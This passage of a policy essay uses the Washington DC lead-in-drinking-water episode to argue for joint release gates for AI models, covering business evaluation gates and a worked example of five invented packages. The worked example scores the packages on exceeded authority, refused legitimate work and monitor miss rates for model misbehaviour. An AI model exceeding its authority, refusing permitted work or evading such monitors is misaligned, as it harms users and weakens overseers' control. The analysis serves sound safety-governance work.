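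The Aqueduct goes back to chlorine for a few weeks each spring. In 2004 the utility used this period to test seven homes with lead pipes. At two of them, lead levels were up to ten times lower with chlorine than with chloramine. But the Aqueduct's manager told The Washington Times (2004) that returning to chlorine permanently would violate EPA regulations. The EPA also warned that doing so might increase cancer risks for everyone the Aqueduct served.

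The Aqueduct and the utility solved the problem by adding another mitigation, orthophosphate, which coats the inside of pipes and reduces lead without requiring a return to chlorine. They tried it in part of the network in June 2004 and extended it to the whole city in August. According to the EPA, lead levels have met the federal standard since the first full monitoring period after that. By-products stayed well below their 1999 peak.

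### The dispute over children's health

In March 2004, health officials tested the blood of people living in homes with more than 300 ppb of lead in the water. Stokes, Onwuche and colleagues (2004) reported in *Blood Lead Levels in Residents of Homes with Elevated Lead* that none of the 201 people with results had blood lead above the level of concern, which was 10 micrograms per decilitre for children. The report, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), concluded that lead in the water had contributed to a small increase in blood lead.

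But more than half of those households used water filters, and officials had already warned families with lead pipes. The tests also came more than three years after the switch, so earlier peaks could have passed. CDC's 2010 *Notice to Readers* said nobody should use these results to judge how much the water had contributed to lead in people's blood.

In 2009, Marc Edwards, Simoni Triantafyllidou and Dana Best reached the much more worrying conclusion that the number of babies and toddlers with elevated blood lead had more than quadrupled compared with the period before 2001, according to the environmental campaign group EWG (2009). Edwards told Renner that the contamination had affected at least "many hundreds of kids".

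A congressional inquiry that year also found that blood tests were missing from the official record and that more children had high lead levels than officials had stated (Leonnig, 2009, *More D.C. Kids Had Elevated Lead Than Stated*). According to CDC's *About Lead in Drinking Water*, adding missing tests lowered the percentage of children with elevated levels in 2003. Both findings can be true if the missing tests included some high results but a larger share of low ones than the tests already on record.

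CDC researchers Brown, Raymond and colleagues (2011), in *Association between children's blood lead levels, lead service lines, and water disinfection*, found that children in homes with lead pipes were at greater risk of high blood lead, even after accounting for the age of the housing. The association was strongest in 2003, when chloramine was the only disinfectant. The evidence that the water contributed to high blood lead is strong, but how many children it harmed is still uncertain.

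Brown and colleagues also found that replacing only part of a home's lead pipe did not reduce the association. Utilities had been using partial replacement as a remedy, so it needed testing too.

### What the paired rules missed

The 1998 rules addressed the conflict the EPA knew about. A utility could not reduce by-products by letting more microbes through unnoticed. But the analysis it had to submit covered only disinfection, so it could follow the procedure without checking how a new disinfectant would affect its pipes.

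Lead already had its own federal rule, with a limit and a test. The missing step was to check lead levels before the whole city drank the treated water. A trial in part of the network, like the later one with orthophosphate, might have revealed the problem, although a short trial could have missed it because lead deposits may take time to change.

In 2007 the EPA began requiring utilities to get approval, usually from the state, for significant changes in treatment. Its guidance also recommends studying corrosion before switching to chloramine.

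### Two gates for business AI

Two published designs for business AI already include parts of a joint gate. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) fixes the configuration of the whole system before testing, including its prompts, tools, guardrails and human reviewers. Any later change triggers a new evaluation.

Each metric has an outer limit, which a system must meet to be used at all, and a stricter inner limit. The business team, the model's owner and the company's risk staff agree on both limits before they see results. A system that misses any outer limit fails. One that meets every inner limit can go into full use. A system that meets every outer limit but misses an inner one can go into use with extra checks and a commitment to reach the inner limits by a set date.

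The gate applies these limits to the pessimistic end of each confidence interval. If an interval includes both limits, the company should collect more samples instead of treating the result as final. It needs about 196 samples when the limits are five percentage points apart and the measured rate is near 85%.

A global bank tried the design on credit memos with two models, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4. Llama met every inner limit. Gemini missed one because it scored exactly 80% on a test that required more than 80%. The bank had not recorded sample sizes or confidence intervals, so nobody can tell whether this difference was real. The trial shows that a company can use the procedure, but not that the procedure gives correct results.

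Writing the limits down revealed mistakes. One inner limit was looser than its outer limit, and under an early plan for another task, the model would have graded itself. Ali and colleagues rank systems with a weighted index. Llama ranked first when the weights were equal, and Gemini ranked first when accuracy counted for more.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* gives each metric one of three modes. In "observe" mode, a failure appears in the report but doesn't affect the decision. In "review" mode, a failure sends the system to a person, and in "block" mode it stops the release. Metrics that rely on an AI judge can't block a release until the company has compared the judge with human graders for that use. In tests on 1,200 answers, a cheap judge gave well-formed, plausible explanations but detected unsupported answers only slightly better than chance.

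The gate also estimates the probability that a new version is worse than the old one by more than three percentage points. Its designers simulated versions whose pass rates were five points lower, using 20 to 200 test cases. A simple comparison of pass rates approved 29% to 42% of these versions, and the gate's stricter setting approved 22% to 35%. That setting also blocked or sent to review 24% to 49% of unchanged versions.

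These improvements may be worthwhile for software that answers questions from company documents, but approving more than a fifth of the versions that are worse would be unacceptable for a catastrophic risk. Neither gate's designers had catastrophic risk in mind. An AI developer could borrow their procedures, but would need its own limits and much stronger evidence.

### Assembling the gate

A gate for AI releases could combine these ideas with the earlier rules in seven steps:

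1. Fix the release package. The developer records the exact model, filters, monitor, permissions and access rules, and uses them in every test. Otherwise it could measure each criterion on whichever configuration does best.
2. Measure every criterion on that package, including those that no mitigation should have changed, as lead should have been measured in Washington. The developer should also look for new risks that the criteria leave out, and can start by measuring them in an "observe" mode.
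3. Apply absolute limits to the few results that no gain elsewhere could excuse. This comes before the budget because the estimates behind a budget are uncertain, and a low estimate should not excuse a terrible test result.
4. Check the total risk against a budget. Several risks that are each just within their limits can add up to too much.
5. Allow small exchanges among the remaining criteria, at rates and up to maximum amounts fixed before testing. This prevents a trivial miss from ruling out a much safer package.
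6. Require more testing if the uncertainty in a result spans a limit. The developer fixes the number of extra tests in advance and holds the package back until they are done. If the result still spans the limit, the package fails.
7. Retest everything after any mitigation changes, because a fix for one criterion can damage another.

The last step takes a lot of work for a developer that adjusts its filters every week. The developer could run the full set of tests after major changes and a smaller set after minor ones, provided the smaller set still covers every criterion. The drinking water rule lists which changes count as significant and lets the state add others. An AI gate would need a similar list, preferably one that the developer can't shorten by itself.

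### Running the five packages through it

The five invented packages show how the steps work together. Suppose the developer chooses these settings before testing:

| Part of the gate | Setting |
|---|---|
| Absolute limits | 5% harmful compliance; 24% missed misbehaviour |
| Risk budget | 10 catastrophes per 10,000 years, using the guesses from the earlier budget example |
| Ordinary limits | 20% missed misbehaviour; 2% exceeded authority; 6% legitimate work refused or stopped |
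| Permitted exchange | Each point of missed misbehaviour above 20% uses up 0.2 points of the package's margin on authority |
| Evidence | One-sided 95% upper bounds for the test results |

The exchange rate comes from the rate of undetected breaches (the breach rate times the miss rate). At the limits of a 2% breach rate and a 20% miss rate, raising the miss rate by one point adds as many undetected breaches as lowering the breach rate by 0.1 points removes. The developer requires twice that reduction, 0.2 points, because the monitor also has to catch other kinds of misbehaviour. The developer must count breaches from records of what the model did, not from the model's written reasoning.

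On the measured figures, the packages get these results:

| Package | Absolute limits | Estimated total risk (budget 10) | Ordinary limits and exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails: 9% harmful compliance | 17.0 | Fails on authority | Reject |
| B | Passes | 13.6 | Fails on authority and legitimate work | Reject |
| C | Fails: 30% missed misbehaviour | 12.0 | Fails: not enough margin on authority | Reject |
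| D | Passes | 14.3 | Passes | Reject |
| E | Passes | 4.3 | Passes: uses 0.2 of its 1.5-point margin on authority | Test further |

D fails only the budget check, and it would pass if the true risks were a third lower than the guesses. It would still need far more testing to show that it met the other limits. E stays within the budget unless the true risks are more than 2.3 times the guesses.

E isn't ready for release yet. With 400 staged cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is 24.4%, just over the absolute limit. Suppose the developer runs one more round with 1,000 fresh tests for each criterion, and E gets the same rates. The upper bound on its breach rate is then about 1.05%, which leaves a margin of 0.95 points on authority. The upper bound on its miss rate is 23.1%, which uses up 0.62 points of that margin, so E passes.

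Whether E passes depends mainly on the absolute limit on missed misbehaviour. At a limit of 20%, E would fail regardless of its other results, and because D is over budget, the developer would release nothing. At 22%, E could still pass, but the developer would need about 4,500 staged cases to show that E met the limit. The exchange rate matters less, because E would pass the second round at any rate up to about 0.3.

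The developer therefore has to decide whether a monitor that misses between 20% and 24% of misbehaviour is dangerous enough to rule out release. Someone who thinks monitoring is the main defence against unforeseen problems could reasonably insist on a 20% limit, but someone who thinks harm rises gradually in that range would not.

### Who should set the exchange rates

A developer gains money and reputation from a release, while much of the harm would fall on other people. Ziosi and colleagues point out that setting risk criteria determines which harms get attention, whom the developer consults and how much risk is acceptable. These are partly questions about values, so technical skill alone does not qualify a developer to answer them.

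In Washington, lower by-product levels benefited everyone who drank the water, but most of the extra lead reached the roughly 18% of homes with lead pipes. Adding up the harm across the city would hide this difference. Accepting more cyberattacks in exchange for fewer refusals could similarly benefit paying users while harming people who have never used the model.

Company committees know the most about a model, can act quickly when it changes, and can see evidence that would be dangerous to publish. But their members work for the company that wants the release, and in some companies the chief executive can overrule them. The three groups that set limits in *EnterpriseVal* are also all inside the company. That may be acceptable when the company bears most of the loss from a bad credit memo, but it is much less acceptable when people outside the company bear the risk.

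Regulators can represent the public and enforce their decisions. EPA's *Stage 1 and Stage 2 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rules* reports that the agency's second by-product rule was developed by an advisory committee with members from state and local government, environmental groups, public health and the water industry. An AI regulator could use a similar committee to set exchange rates. But such committees are slow, and AI developers release new models every few months.

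Regulators also make mistakes. The EPA chose the corrosion treatment that failed in Washington, and the inquiry there criticised the "muted" response of the EPA and other agencies after lead levels rose.

Outside reviewers can check a developer's evidence without having a stake in the release. But they usually depend on the developer for access and often can't stop a release. They also have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

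A sensible division would have a public body that includes people who bear the risks set the absolute limits and the acceptable ranges for the exchange rates. The developer could propose exact rates within those ranges, and outside reviewers could check the measurements and calculations. Where no regulator has this role, a developer could let an independent panel set the limits and could publish the panel's reasons. This arrangement would be weaker because the developer could replace the panel.

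### Is a flexible gate easier to bend?

Critics can object that every adjustable setting gives the developer another way to approve the package it wants. In the example, raising one absolute limit from 20% to 24% lets E pass, and lowering the guessed risks by a third would bring D within budget. A team under pressure to release could find a respectable argument for either change, whereas anyone can see that 21% exceeds a fixed limit of 20%.

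Fixed limits can be manipulated too, as the five missing lead samples show. The chair of the Washington utility's board complained that the federal rule, its enforcement and the utility's own efforts had focused on "how to achieve a passing score". A strict gate may also create pressure to change its limits when it rejects a package that looks safer than the one it accepts. But a flexible gate has more settings to manipulate, so it needs stronger safeguards.

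Most importantly, the developer should publish the settings before testing, apply any change only to the next release, and report that release's verdict under both the old and new settings. The developer should also limit how many exchanges one package can use, and leave the ordinary limits unchanged after approving an exception.

A joint gate could also borrow protections from the two business gates. *AGO AI Quality Gate* saves copies of the test data and settings so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. *EnterpriseVal* recalculates its index with alternative weights to show how much the ranking depends on them. Outside reviewers would still need the original test logs, including failed runs.

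A developer could still choose lax settings at the start, so somebody else should set the most important ones. There is little evidence on whether flexible gates lead to worse decisions. Ali and colleagues expect companies to reverse fewer approvals when a gate requires every limit to be met than when it uses a weighted average, but they have not tested this.

A developer that will not publish its settings in advance or let outsiders check its results should use fixed limits, even if that means rejecting a package like E.
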